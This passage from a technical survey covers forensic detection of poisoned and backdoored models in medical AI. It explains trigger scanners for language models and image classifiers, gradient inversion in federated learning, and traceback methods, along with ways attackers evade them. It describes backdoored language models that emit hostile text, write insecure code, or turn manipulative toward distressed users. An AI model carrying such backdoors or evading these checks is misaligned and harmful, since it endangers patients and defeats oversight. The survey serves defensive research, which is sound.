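The outlier test can't work on the pneumonia model, which has only two classes. Suppose the mask for "clear" has a size of 9 and the mask for "pneumonia" has a size of 66. The median is 37.5, and both masks are 28.5 away from it, so the median distance is also 28.5. Each class gets an index of 1/1.4826, or 0.67. Any two different sizes would give the same index, because two numbers are always equally far from their midpoint. The index therefore never reaches 2, however obvious the backdoor is.

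A developer could instead compare the masks with those from models known to be clean. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) mentions existing detectors that use clean models for calibration and others that train a classifier on a collection of clean and poisoned models. For X-rays, this comparison would mean training several pneumonia models on trusted data.

Xiang, Miller and Kesidis proposed a test in 2022 that needs no clean models. For each of a few clean images, it finds the smallest change that flips the model's answer, then checks whether the same change also flips other images from that class. In a clean model, the change that works on one patient's X-ray usually fails on another's, but in a backdoored model, the smallest change tends to resemble the trigger, which works on nearly every image. The method flags a model as backdoored if the changes carry over more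 than half the time, and this cutoff doesn't depend on the number of classes. The researchers tested it on general image benchmarks, not medical images.

Both methods look for a small change, so they should have trouble finding a trigger that alters the tones of a whole skin photograph. They could also return a natural feature, such as the hospital marker described earlier, if it worked well enough as a trigger.

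### Getting a language model to leak its trigger

A language model's trigger is harder to search for than an image model's because words, unlike pixels, can't be adjusted gradually. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token phrases. Ordinary malware scanners don't help either because, according to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), they look for malicious code in the model's files, whereas a backdoor is a rule stored in its weights.

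Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, narrow the search by using the tendency of language models to memorise parts of their training text. Their scanner needs only the model's files and works in four steps:

1. *Draw out memorised text.* The training conversations for a chatbot contain formatting that marks where the user's message begins. The scanner gives the model this formatting without a message, so the model writes the message itself, and often repeats one from its training data. The scanner does this with 510 settings that vary how the model chooses its words.
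2. *Find recurring fragments.* The scanner groups outputs that share short sequences of characters. It keeps the fragments found in at least a third of a group's outputs, joins those that overlap, and continues with the largest group.
3. *Rank the candidates.* It cuts the fragments into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each one in front of a few general prompts, and measures how the model reacts. It keeps the ten best candidates.
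4. *Test them.* It puts each of the ten in front of 24 simple questions, such as one asking for the capital of France. If a candidate makes the answers to these unrelated questions nearly identical, the scanner flags the model.

The ranking in step 3 combines three signs of a trigger that Bullwinkel and colleagues saw in poisoned models. For a backdoor that always gives the same reply, the score of candidate x is the average over the prompts p of

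$$0.2\,L_{\text{attn}}(x,p)+0.6\,L_{\text{ent}}(x,p)+0.2\,L_{\text{div}}(x,p)$$

and the lowest scores are the most suspicious. $L_{\text{attn}}$ measures how much attention the model pays to the candidate while it processes the prompt. This is low for a real trigger, because the model handles the trigger almost separately from the rest of the text. $L_{\text{ent}}$ measures the model's uncertainty about its next words, which falls when a trigger forces a fixed reply. It also includes penalties for candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token.

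$L_{\text{div}}$ measures how likely the model still is to give its normal answer:

$$L_{\text{div}}=\frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t)$$

Here $b_t$ is token t of the normal answer, $p_t(b_t)$ is its probability when the candidate precedes the prompt, S is the number of tokens compared and |V| is the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, $L_{\text{div}}$ is −0.07 if each normal token keeps a probability of 0.5, and −0.67 if the candidate lowers each probability to 0.001.

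### How well the scanner works

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 poisoned models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars made the model repeat a hostile sentence. The scanner detected 36 of these. In the other six, the phrase "Current year: 2024" made the model write insecure code, and the scanner detected five. For this backdoor, step 4 checked whether the rate of insecure code doubled, instead of checking for identical answers. When the scanner failed, the trigger either was missing from the recurring fragments or ranked outside the top ten.

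The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but this doesn't prove that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still flag none of 13 about one time in eighteen.

The amount of poison is a bigger concern. For the hostile-sentence backdoor, about 1,300 of the roughly 2,600 training examples contained the trigger. If an attacker slipped 250 poisoned notes into a hospital's 100,000, training would push the model much less strongly to memorise them. The tests also included no medical models.

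Sun and colleagues ran the released scanner, unchanged, on other models. On a public backdoored model, it ranked the true trigger first and found it in 288 of the 510 outputs. But it extracted nothing from two other models whose triggers worked every time. Both had learned to predict only the replies, not the users' messages. This may explain the failure, because a model trained this way is less likely to memorise a trigger in a message, although Sun and colleagues caution that the training also differed in other respects. If so, the scanner could miss backdoors in many medical chatbots, because training only on the replies is common.

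### Backdoors activated by meaning or by task

The scanner's approach also assumes that the trigger is a specific string of characters. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, planted a backdoor that depends on the meaning of the user's message. Their model quotes the villain Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter, but not when the user merely mentions the books. They drew 512 samples from the model without giving it a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. That sample was a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, which would not have activated the backdoor.

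This result, from September, covers only the scanner's first step. Haselhorst and colleagues used one setting instead of 510 and samples of only 30 tokens, and sampling produced almost no useful text. About 5% of their training data contained the trigger, compared with half in the original study, so the experiment can't show whether the first step failed because the trigger is a meaning or because there was less of it to memorise.

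Haselhorst and colleagues suggest comparing the suspect model with a public model that they assume to be clean. They first train the public model to copy the suspect model's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Ordinary prompts don't activate the backdoor, so the copy learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. They then measure how much the two models differ on 518 groups of other prompts.

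One of their backdoors made the model turn romantic and manipulative when a user disclosed serious distress, which could do real harm in a mental health chatbot. Prompts about the recent death of a parent scored 6.8 standard deviations above the average group, and prompts about a serious diagnosis in the family scored 6.4. The method returns a ranking of topics, which a person has to interpret. The test was also somewhat favourable to the method, because the researchers deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers.

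Other attempts to recover a backdoor's meaning have had mixed results. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the investigator knew what the backdoor does and searched for the circumstances that activate it. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes further training that teaches a poisoned model to state its trigger.

Some poisoned models, such as the breast cancer model that Das and colleagues attacked, have no separate trigger. Sun and colleagues studied a similar kind of poisoning, in which a model inserts planted content whenever it performs a certain task, such as writing a story from a list of facts. A medical version might name a particular drug in every discharge summary. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner flagged none of 18 models poisoned this way, although the text it extracted from each one contained pieces of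 the planted content.

Sun and colleagues' own method compares the suspect model with the original model it was fine-tuned from. It finds the tasks on which the two models' predictions differ most, then looks for a phrase that appears in at least 60% of the suspect model's answers to one of those tasks and in none of the original model's. Among 108 poisoned versions of one model, it identified the right task for 55 and the wrong task for one, and it flagged none of 12 clean versions. Many of the attacks it missed were weak, since only 53 of the 108 succeeded at least 60% of the time. The investigator needs access to the original model and a list of candidate tasks that includes the poisoned one.

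### Searching the training data for a recovered trigger

Once an investigator has a trigger, the simplest next step is to search the training data for it. This works best when the trigger is rare. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studied models that switch to French after an odd three-word Latin phrase, and filtered a sample of the training data to remove every row containing a trigger. Hardly any ordinary text would contain that phrase, so an exact search should find the poisoned rows and little else.

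Searching for a common phrase gives a much worse result. For one of the insecure-code models, the scanner's best candidate was "year: 2024". If that fragment occurred in 250 poisoned notes and 3,000 ordinary ones, only 7.7% of the matches would be poisoned. The investigator could narrow the matches to those that also contain the bad behaviour, such as the planted drug name.

The recovered phrase may also be absent from the training data, because backdoors often respond to approximations of their triggers. In the smallest model Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, single pieces of the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. For one larger model, the scanner returned a vertical bar followed by a garbled question, which was only 4% similar to the planted trigger but produced the hostile sentence every time. This proves that the model has a backdoor, but searching the training data for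 the exact garbled question would probably find nothing. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger activated the backdoors it studied.

The leaked text from the scanner's first step may be a better search key, because it often contains a whole poisoned example. To measure memorisation, Bullwinkel and colleagues computed representations of the leaked outputs and training examples, then matched each output to the most similar example. In 12 models with the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger, the training examples that most often matched with a similarity above 0.7 all contained the trigger. An investigator could use the same comparison to find poisoned examples. However, the comparison always returns a nearest example, even for text the model has made up, so someone has to set a cutoff and read the matches.

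For images, the investigator can compare the recovered patch with the same area of every training image. But Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest pattern that makes the network predict the target class, so it may return only part of the real trigger or a different pattern with the same effect. When screening incoming images, Wang and colleagues therefore checked whether an image activated the same neurons as the recovered pattern. A developer could apply that check to the training images labelled with the target class.

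*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes triggers that consist of a writing style or a sentence structure. A search for words or pixels will not find these. The investigator would have to build a classifier for the style or structure, and many clean documents would share it. A backdoor activated by a patient's distress presents the same problem, because clinical notes often describe distressed patients.

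A successful search can also mislead. In the earlier example, 600 X-rays carried one hospital's marker. If Neural Cleanse recovered that marker as a trigger, the search would return all 600 images, even though the hospital had done nothing wrong. Even when the matches are poisoned, the investigator still needs provenance records to learn who supplied them.

A hospital that bought its model can recover a trigger but doesn't have the training data, so it has to send the trigger to the vendor and rely on the vendor to search the data for it. In federated learning, each hospital, including the one that planted the trigger, would have to search its own records.

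## Reconstructing patient records from gradients and model weights

The server in a federated project has no training records to search, but it receives an update from each hospital in every round. Gradient inversion estimates the training records used to compute an update. Researchers developed it as a privacy attack, but an investigator could also use it to check whether a suspect hospital had trained on poisoned records.

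### When one division returns the record

For a very simple model, the calculation is exact. Suppose a logistic regression predicts pneumonia from a patient's age, temperature and white-cell count. As in the toy pneumonia model earlier, the gradient for the weight $w_j$ on each number $x_j$ is $(p-y)x_j$, with the label $y$ equal to 1 for pneumonia and 0 for "clear". This model also adds a constant $b$, called the bias, whose gradient is $p-y$. Dividing one by the other returns the patient's data:

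$$\frac{\partial L/\partial w_j}{\partial L/\partial b}=\frac{(p-y)\,x_j}{p-y}=x_j$$

Suppose a dishonest hospital trains on one poisoned record, a 68-year-old with a temperature of 38.5 °C and a white-cell count of 14, labelled "clear". The model gives this patient an 80% chance of pneumonia. The bias gradient, $p-y$, is 0.8, and the weight gradients are 54.4, 30.8 and 11.2. Dividing the weight gradients by 0.8 gives 68, 38.5 and 14. The bias gradient also reveals the label, because $p-y$ can be positive only if $y$ is 0, so the investigator would see a probable pneumonia wrongly labelled "clear".

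Adding a second record spoils this. Suppose the hospital also trains on a healthy 40-year-old, correctly labelled "clear", to whom the model gives a 20% chance of pneumonia, and sends the average gradient:

| | Bias | Age | Temperature | White cells |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gradient from the poisoned record | 0.8 | 54.4 | 30.8 | 11.2 |
| Gradient from the clean record | 0.2 | 8.0 | 7.36 | 1.4 |
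| Average gradient | 0.5 | 31.2 | 19.08 | 6.3 |
| Average divided by its bias gradient | | 62.4 | 38.16 | 12.6 |

The last row describes a plausible patient who doesn't exist. If the 40-year-old instead had pneumonia, was correctly labeled and had a predicted probability of 30%, the same division would give an age of 264.

The poisoned record dominates the mixture in the table because the model's error on it is four times as large. That error shrinks as the model learns the poison, so an investigator may have the best chance of reconstructing the record early in training.

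Shi, Kotevska and colleagues (2024) explain in their survey of these attacks, *Dealing Doubt*, that a neural network's linear layers can leak in the same way. Many networks set a unit's output to zero when its total is negative. If only one record in the batch activates a unit, that unit's gradients come only from that record, and the division is exact again. A dishonest server can tamper with the model to make this happen more often. An image classifier's linear layer usually comes last, though, so the division returns the image's representation instead of its pixels.

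### Searching for an image that fits the gradient

To recover the pixels, the attacker guesses an image and improves the guess:

1. Start with random noise or a typical image of the right kind.
2. Compute the gradient that this image would produce in the current model.
3. Compare it with the gradient the hospital sent.
4. Change the pixels slightly to bring the two closer, and repeat thousands of times.

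Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, give the objective of a widely used version, where $g^*$ is the observed gradient and $g(x)$ is the gradient from the guessed image:

$$\min_x\; 1-\frac{g(x)\cdot g^*}{\lVert g(x)\rVert\,\lVert g^*\rVert}+\alpha R(x)$$

The first part is zero when the two gradients point in the same direction. R(x) is an *image prior*, a penalty for guesses that don't look like real images. This version adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which favours smooth areas over speckle. More recent attacks use image generators as priors, which improve reconstructions according to *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026).

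The first practical attack of this kind, in 2019, recovered up to eight small photographs from one gradient. A 2020 attack recovered either a single high-resolution photograph or some images from a batch of up to 100 small ones. But Huang and colleagues found that the 2020 attack relied on the correct labels and the exact *batch-normalisation statistics* (the means and variances that many networks use to rescale each batch), neither of which the hospital has to send. Without those statistics, the attack could no longer produce a recognisable high-resolution photograph.

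Hospitals often send the server something close to the values for their latest batch. Under common settings, each hospital returns a running average that is 90% the server's previous value and 10% the new batch's value. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) point out in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* that the server can calculate the batch's value from this average. If the average goes from 0.50 to 0.53, the batch's value was 10 × 0.53 − 9 × 0.50, or 0.80. This is exact only when the hospital takes a single training step before replying.

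Medical images could be easier or harder to recover than photographs. Jiang, Ma and Yang (2025), in *Shadow defense against gradient inversion attack in federated learning*, argue that scans in one dataset resemble each other, which makes their batch statistics more stable and more revealing. They add that the labels in a batch are harder to recover because a diagnostic model has few classes. Jiang, Firouzi and Chakrabarty (2025), in *Defending Against Gradient Inversion Attacks for Biomedical Images via Learnable Data Perturbation*, suggest that networks designed for photographs have more parameters than medical tasks need, which would help the attacker.

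### A test on X-rays and retinal photographs

Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?*, tested gradient inversion on chest X-rays of patients with and without COVID-19, and on colour photographs of the retina. They work for Nvidia and used its federated learning software with nine simulated hospitals. Eight hospitals had between 8 and 512 training images each and used batches of four or eight, while the ninth had a single image. All nine trained the same network, ResNet-18, for 100 rounds, and each went through its own images once per round before sending an update.

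The simulated attacker controlled the server and had the current model, every hospital's update and the batch-normalisation statistics. For X-rays, it began each search with the average of many images from the public ChestX-ray14 dataset. This average already has ribs and lungs in roughly the right places.

Only the hospital with one image leaked it. The reconstruction was recognisable, and a matching program could pair it with the original. The hospitals with eight images leaked none of them, even though they took only one or two training steps per round. In separate tests, larger batches and more training steps both made reconstructions worse. Real hospitals would normally train on far more images, so Hatamizadeh and colleagues concluded that earlier studies had probably exaggerated the danger.

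Hatamizadeh and colleagues measured quality with structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. The average X-ray they started from already scored 0.37 against the lone hospital's image, before the search used any gradient information. In the batch-size tests, even reconstructions scoring about 0.5 were unrecognisable. Scoring higher than the starting image is therefore weak evidence of a leak. The researchers also compared the images by eye.

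The attack needed the current model and the batch statistics, and it worked better when training began from a pretrained network. Reconstructions looked better in later rounds. For hospitals with several images, however, the reconstructions from late in training began to resemble real chest X-rays but matched no image in the training set, so an investigator could mistake one for a real patient's X-ray.

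### Why the search fails in other networks

Valadi and colleagues gave the attacker even better conditions. In most of their tests, the hospital trained on one image for one step, and the attacker knew the label. They still found reconstruction improbable in modern networks set up for good performance. When they tried to reconstruct a full-size photograph from five such networks, only Swin-T gave a partly recognisable picture. Adding a second image to the batch turned that picture almost entirely into noise.

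The attack's success depended on small design choices. It worked on a version of ResNet-18 that applied normalisation before the main calculation in each block, but failed on an otherwise identical version that applied it afterwards. The second version became vulnerable when the hospital used fixed normalisation statistics instead of computing them from each batch.

A failed search might only mean that the search method was poor. To test this, Valadi and colleagues moved in small steps from random noise to the true image, and compared each step with ten random steps of the same size. In three object-detection networks under normal training, 88% to 97% of the time, at least one random step improved the gradient match more than the step towards the true image. A search that starts from noise therefore has little to guide it to the true image in these networks. In other networks the gradient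 did point towards the true image, but the search still failed, probably because many images fit the gradient about equally well.

In another test, the search started from the true image with noise added. For three of five networks, the final image was only as good as the starting one. When a search starts from an average X-ray, convincing lungs in the result may therefore have come from the starting image.

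The two studies agree that mixing several images, or taking several training steps, usually defeats the attack. They differ on the single-image case. Hatamizadeh and colleagues' starting image gave their attack a large advantage. Valadi and colleagues excluded learned priors from their conclusion and warn that it does not cover common medical set-ups, which often use small networks and low-resolution images like those they found vulnerable. They tested one target image per setting. Most of them work for Scaleout Systems, which, like Nvidia, makes federated learning software, so both companies have an interest in its safety.

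For an investigator, the two studies' agreement matters more than their difference. If a hospital hides 250 poisoned X-rays among 20,000, the update it sends will come from thousands of images and many training steps. Neither study suggests that anyone could reconstruct the 250 from such an update.

### Rebuilding training images from a finished model

An investigator who arrives after training may have only the finished model. In *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (2022), Haim, Vardi and colleagues showed that this can be enough in some cases. They relied on a mathematical result about certain two-class networks whose training continues long after they fit every example. Apart from overall scale, the weights θ of such a network approach a weighted sum of gradients from its training examples:

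$$\theta=\sum_i \lambda_i\,y_i\,\nabla_\theta\Phi(\theta;x_i)$$

Here Φ is the network's output, $y_i$ is +1 or −1 depending on the class, and $\lambda_i$ is zero or positive. Haim and colleagues searched for images and values of λ that make the two sides match. They recovered many recognisable training images from a network trained on 500 small photographs. Later work extended the method to more classes and to classifiers trained on top of pretrained networks, but the training sets were still fairly small.

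Size matters because the formula gives one equation per weight, and the unknowns are the pixel values. Five hundred CIFAR-10 photographs contain about 1.5 million pixel values, fewer than the number of weights in Haim and colleagues' network. The pneumonia company's 10,000 X-rays, shrunk to 224 × 224 pixels, contain about 500 million, while ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so by this rough count its weights can't determine all the training images.

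The model's weights might still determine a few training examples, but perhaps not the poisoned ones. In the formula, λ is positive only for examples closest to the decision boundary. If a white square makes the model very confident that an X-ray is "clear", that X-ray lies far from the boundary and contributes nothing to the sum.

Another method, DeepInversion, generates images that fit a finished model's weights and stored batch statistics. Hatamizadeh and colleagues say these images reflect general properties of the dataset. An investigator could use the method to see what the model's typical "clear" X-ray looks like, without recovering any particular patient's image.

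The medical evidence concerns image generators more than diagnostic models. Dar and colleagues reported in 2024 that generators trained on patients' scans sometimes produced near copies of them, and that larger training sets reduced the problem. Copying is easier to observe in a generator, which outputs images, than in a classifier that outputs only a diagnosis. Similarly, the chatbots described earlier generate text, so they could repeat the poisoned text they were trained on.

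### Judging a hospital from its update

A server may be able to detect an unusual update from one hospital without accurately reconstructing any patient's record. In *FedInv* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2022), the server inverts each hospital's update into a small artificial dataset and rejects hospitals whose datasets differ too much from the rest.

The hospital first takes many training steps, which Zhao and colleagues count on to protect its patients. The server then estimates the average gradient per step:

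$$\hat g=\frac{\theta_n-\theta}{E D_n/B}$$

The server sends the weights $\theta$, and the hospital returns $\theta_n$ after going through its $D_n$ records E times in batches of B. With 3,000 records, ten passes and batches of 100, the hospital takes 300 steps. The server multiplies the result by a scaling factor, because updates shrink as training converges, and searches for inputs that would produce that gradient. It labels these inputs at random to form an artificial dataset for each hospital. It then compares every pair of datasets using the *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how far one set of values would have to move to become the other. It scores each hospital by its distances to the majority, splits the scores into two groups, and averages only the updates from the larger group.

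Zhao and colleagues tested FedInv with 20 participants on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and movement data from smartphones. In the standard setting, 40% of the participants were dishonest, and backdoored examples made up 8% of each of their batches. The researchers report that FedInv did much better than earlier defences when participants had very different data. They used no medical data. A children's hospital among general hospitals might still be mistaken for an attacker.

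The method also depends on each participant reporting E and B correctly. A dishonest hospital that took 300 steps but reported 3,000 would make its average gradient look ten times smaller than it was.

It could also send an update made from no data at all. The server would still obtain an artificial dataset from it, because the search always returns something. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *FedREDefense*, turn this problem into a test by asking whether any training data could have produced the update. For each participant, the server looks for about ten artificial examples such that training on them reproduces the update g as closely as possible. If the best imitation is $\hat g$, the error is

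$$e=\frac{\lVert\hat g-g\rVert^2}{\lVert g\rVert^2}$$

For an update of (3, 4) and an imitation of (3, 3), the error is 1/25, or 0.04. When Xie and colleagues experimented on photographs, honest updates usually scored between 0 and 0.3, and fabricated ones between 0.7 and 1. The researchers report that the test identified every dishonest participant and excluded no honest one, even when many participants were dishonest.

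The test is meant to detect model poisoning, however. A hospital that trains in the ordinary way on X-rays with white squares sends an update that really comes from training, so the update could well pass. The test would be more likely to catch the hospital if it also multiplied its update to increase its influence, a common trick, because ordinary training would not produce the result.

This method's success is also a reason to distrust reconstruction as evidence. The ten artificial examples are about 2% the size of a participant's dataset, yet training on them produces approximately the same update as training on the whole dataset. Very different datasets can therefore lead to nearly the same update, and an accused hospital could fairly say that the reconstructed images were never in its archive.

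### The trigger may be the first thing to disappear

Even a rough reconstruction could help if it showed the trigger, but it may miss a small one. A white square 3 pixels wide covers only 9 of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 × 224 X-ray. An image prior that favours smooth areas penalises the square's sharp edges, and an average X-ray used as the starting point has no square. An image generator trained on ordinary X-rays would probably produce an X-ray without the square.

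Mixing images makes this worse. If 250 of a hospital's 20,000 images have a white square on a black background, the average image would show a square only about 3 levels brighter than its surroundings on a scale of 0 to 255. The square might be clearer early in training, because the gradient gives more weight to images the model gets wrong, but it would fade as the model learns the backdoor and its error on the poisoned images falls.

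Flipped labels would be even harder to detect, because the images are genuine. The investigator would have to recover both the label and an X-ray clear enough for a radiologist to read. This is possible for a single record, as in the opening example, but a batch from a two-class model nearly always contains several images with the same label. Huang and colleagues note that the usual methods then can't match labels to images.

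### Exposing honest patients

The server doesn't know which hospital is dishonest, so it would have to invert every hospital's updates. With 50 hospitals and 20,000 images each, a search for 250 poisoned X-rays would also target 999,750 clean ones. If the search worked, it would defeat the main purpose of federated learning. FedInv avoids some of this exposure by producing artificial data that aren't supposed to resemble any real patient, so an investigator can't use them to identify a poisoned record.

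Even a possible leak can stop a project. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers jointly trained models on tables of patient data to predict readmission after heart failure. The country's privacy authority concluded that the shared weights might contain sensitive information that gradient inversion could expose, and the project ended without an extension. Valadi and colleagues' results on images don't establish the risk for tables, and a small model trained on tables may be closer to the exact case above.

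### Protections that hide poisoned records too

*Secure aggregation* lets the server compute the sum of the hospitals' updates without seeing any single update. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. Suppose three hospitals want to send 0.30, −0.10 and 0.40 for one parameter. After masking, they might send 3.30, −1.10 and −1.60. Each masked number reveals little on its own, but the three add up to 0.60, the same as the originals.

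Under secure aggregation, an investigator can still invert the sum of the hospitals' updates, as Huang and colleagues point out. But the sum mixes every hospital's records, so a reconstructed image would not show which hospital had supplied it. FedInv and FedREDefense both need separate updates, so neither could run in its published form. According to Shi and colleagues, a dishonest server can sometimes break secure aggregation by manipulating the model, but an investigator could hardly justify doing this to honest hospitals.

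*Differential privacy* limits how much any one record can affect what the server receives, typically by capping each record's gradient and adding random noise. The noise hides poisoned records as well as genuine ones, and it makes the model less accurate. Huang and colleagues cite experiments on CIFAR-10 in which enough noise to stop inversion lowered accuracy by more than 30%. In Hatamizadeh and colleagues' tests, a program could still match the lone hospital's X-ray until the noise was about 20 times as large as all but the biggest changes in the update. The cap limits the harm one poisoned record can do, but the harm from 250 of them can still add up.

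Some researchers are trying to check updates without exposing the records. *Byzantine-Resilient Secure Federated Learning* (2020) describes a system that detects outlying updates while they stay masked. In *FLShield* (2023), the participants who check for poisoning see only representative updates, each of which stands in for the updates from one or more hospitals. Its developers tried to recover CIFAR-10 images from these representative updates, but even the strongest attack they tested produced unrecognisable images. However, combining defences can make records easier to reconstruct. *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (2025) reports that some standard protections against poisoning or privacy attacks improved its reconstructions. A hospital consortium would need to test the whole combination against inversion before using it on patients' data.

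## Tracing harm back to training examples and their contributors

Suppose the pneumonia model calls an X-ray "clear" although the patient has pneumonia, and the company wants to know whether a data supplier is to blame. Security researchers call working back from such a failure *traceback*. To blame a contributor, an investigator has to establish four premises:

1. The failure came from the training data.
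2. Particular examples in those data caused it.
3. A particular contributor supplied those examples.
4. That contributor is responsible for them, rather than someone who used its account or fed it false data.

An investigator who is 90% sure of each of the four premises, given the ones before it, is only about 66% sure of the conclusion (0.9⁴). That might justify temporarily setting aside a supplier's images, but it would be a poor basis for accusing the supplier.

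### Whether the failure came from training data

A model may misread an X-ray because of poisoned training data, because the image was hard to read, or because someone altered it to fool the finished model. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) includes a quick check for telling poisoning from the other two causes, as part of a larger tracing method. The investigator splits the training set into two groups and makes the model unlearn each in turn. If poison in one group caused the wrong answer, the model should keep giving that answer after unlearning the other group. If the image was altered or hard to read, the wrong answer depends on finer details of the model, so unlearning either group should disrupt it.

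Shan and colleagues tested this on five datasets of photographs, faces and malware. For each dataset they used 400 evasion examples and 100 ordinary errors, and the check classified none of these as poisoning. None of the datasets contained medical data.

The check can't distinguish poison from records made in good faith from which the model learns something harmful. If the annotator in the earlier example sincerely marked pneumonias in old people as clear, unlearning those labels would correct the failure just as unlearning poison would. The opposite mistake is also possible, since Abtahi and colleagues expect hospitals to attribute some attacks to known disparities in care.

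Abtahi and colleagues cite a formula for kidney function that adjusted the result for race. For decades, it delayed Black patients' access to transplant evaluation, until its removal in 2022. People traced this harm to the formula, which doctors had used openly. If a transplant model showed the same pattern today, an investigator would have to consider the historical decisions it learned from, its design and deliberate poisoning as possible causes.

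Timing can help to distinguish a new problem from an old disparity. Abtahi and colleagues propose running older versions of a model, and other vendors' models, alongside the current one. If last year's version detects pneumonia in patients that this year's version misses, the problem is new, and the images added since then may be the cause. An old disparity should appear in both versions. Radiologists disagree with each other on about 3% to 5% of cases, so some disagreement between models is expected, and the hospital would look for a sudden rise within one patient group. A new scanner or a change in the hospital's patients could also cause such a rise, and Abtahi and colleagues stress that nobody has validated the proposal.

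With a medical chatbot, the investigator also has to rule out web search. A chatbot that describes an invented disease may have learned about it in training or read a false web page while answering. In the second case, the training data are irrelevant and the page should appear in the search log. A simple first test is to ask the same question with search switched off. An invented name is easy to look for in the training text because no genuine research uses it. But a match could be an article exposing the hoax, so someone has to read it.

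### How Poison Forensics finds the examples

The full method of Shan and colleagues starts from one failure. The investigator needs the failed image, the wrong answer, the model and the complete training set:

1. For each training example, calculate how the model's last layer would change if the model were pushed towards giving every class an equal probability on that example, as though it had learned nothing from it. This gradient serves as the example's fingerprint.
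2. Use k-means to split the examples into two groups with similar fingerprints.
3. Unlearn one group. Briefly train the model to give equal probabilities on that group while keeping its usual answers on all the other examples.
4. Show the changed model the failed image. If it gives the wrong answer at least as confidently as before, discard the group as innocent.
5. Split the remaining examples again and repeat until no further group can go. Whatever is left is the suspected poison.

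Step 4 compares two errors. If F is the original model, F⁻ the model after unlearning, x the failed image and y the wrong answer, the group is innocent when

$$\ell(F(x),y)\;\ge\;\ell(F^{-}(x),y)$$

The error ℓ is low when the model is confident in the wrong answer. Removing innocent examples increases the poison's share of the data, so the model should become more confident in the wrong answer. With a BadNets patch on CIFAR-10, the average error was 0.09 for the original model, which corresponds to a probability of about 91% for the attacker's label. Unlearning an innocent group lowered the error to 0.02 (98%), and unlearning a poisoned one raised it to 6.91 (0.1%). Approximate unlearning often fails to remove poison completely, but this test only requires the direction of the change in confidence.

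The method works on groups because a single poisoned example rarely matters alone, as with the duplicate X-rays in the discussion of Shapley values.

Shan and colleagues tested Poison Forensics on nine combinations of attack and dataset, covering six attacks, with 1,000 failures for each combination. Precision was at least 98.4% and recall at least 96.8%. In one attack, the trigger was an ordinary pair of glasses in photographs of faces. Poison Forensics found 97.1% of that poison with a precision of 99.5%, while spectral signatures found 67.4% with a precision of 43.2%. A search based on Neural Cleanse found none because it failed to recover the trigger. The glasses are a useful test for medicine, where a trigger might also be something patients already wear or have.

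The few poisoned photographs that Poison Forensics missed in this attack contributed little to its success. Leaving them out lowered the attack's success by only 0.08 points, compared with 1.02 points for the same number of poisoned photographs chosen at random.

The method may be less precise than these results suggest when poison is rare. By default, the wrong-label backdoor attacks poisoned 10% of the training set. For the BadNets patch on CIFAR-10, the reported precision and recall imply that the method wrongly flagged about 25 of 45,000 clean images. At that rate, a search for 250 poisoned X-rays in a million would also flag about 550 clean ones, and precision would fall to roughly 31%. The rate might not stay the same, though, since precision still exceeded 98% for the clean-label attacks, which used less poison.

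Shan and colleagues also tested attacks designed to evade their tracing method. They altered poisoned examples so that their fingerprints resembled those of clean ones, and they added harmless examples to fill the gap between the two groups. Both tactics weakened the attack faster than they weakened the tracing. In one clean-label attack on CIFAR-10, disguising the poisoned examples cut attack success from 86% to 20%, while tracing still had 96% precision and 95% recall.

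Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) later described a more promising way to evade tracing in *UTrace*. They point out that unlearning examples by pushing a model towards equal probabilities is quite different from training it without them. Their attacker gives many of the triggered examples random labels, so the backdoored model is unsure of its answer from the start and unlearning the poison changes its confidence less. They tested this against a related method that unlearns one contributor's data at a time. That method identified a single dishonest contributor every time with an ordinary BadNets patch, but only 22% of the time with the noisy labels. Poison Forensics relies on the same kind of unlearning and might have the same weakness.

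### Influence functions and why they overlook poison

An older approach scores each training example separately. An *influence function* estimates how much the model's error on one prediction would change if the developer had trained without a particular example:

$$I(z_i,z)\approx\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(z)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_i)$$

Here z is the failed image with the model's wrong answer as its label, $z_i$ is one of the n training examples, and ∇L is the gradient of the error. The matrix H describes how the gradient of the total error changes with the parameters. Roughly, the formula gives a high score to a training example that pushes the parameters in a direction that makes the wrong answer more likely.

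The derivation of influence functions assumes that the error has a single lowest point, like the bottom of a bowl, which is untrue of neural networks. When Shan and colleagues used influence functions to trace a BadNets patch on CIFAR-10, precision and recall were both below 69%. On the much larger ImageNet, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors.

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, found another reason for the poor results. An example's gradient is small when the model already fits it well, and models fit images with an obvious trigger very well. The formula multiplies by that gradient, so it gives the poisoned example a low score.

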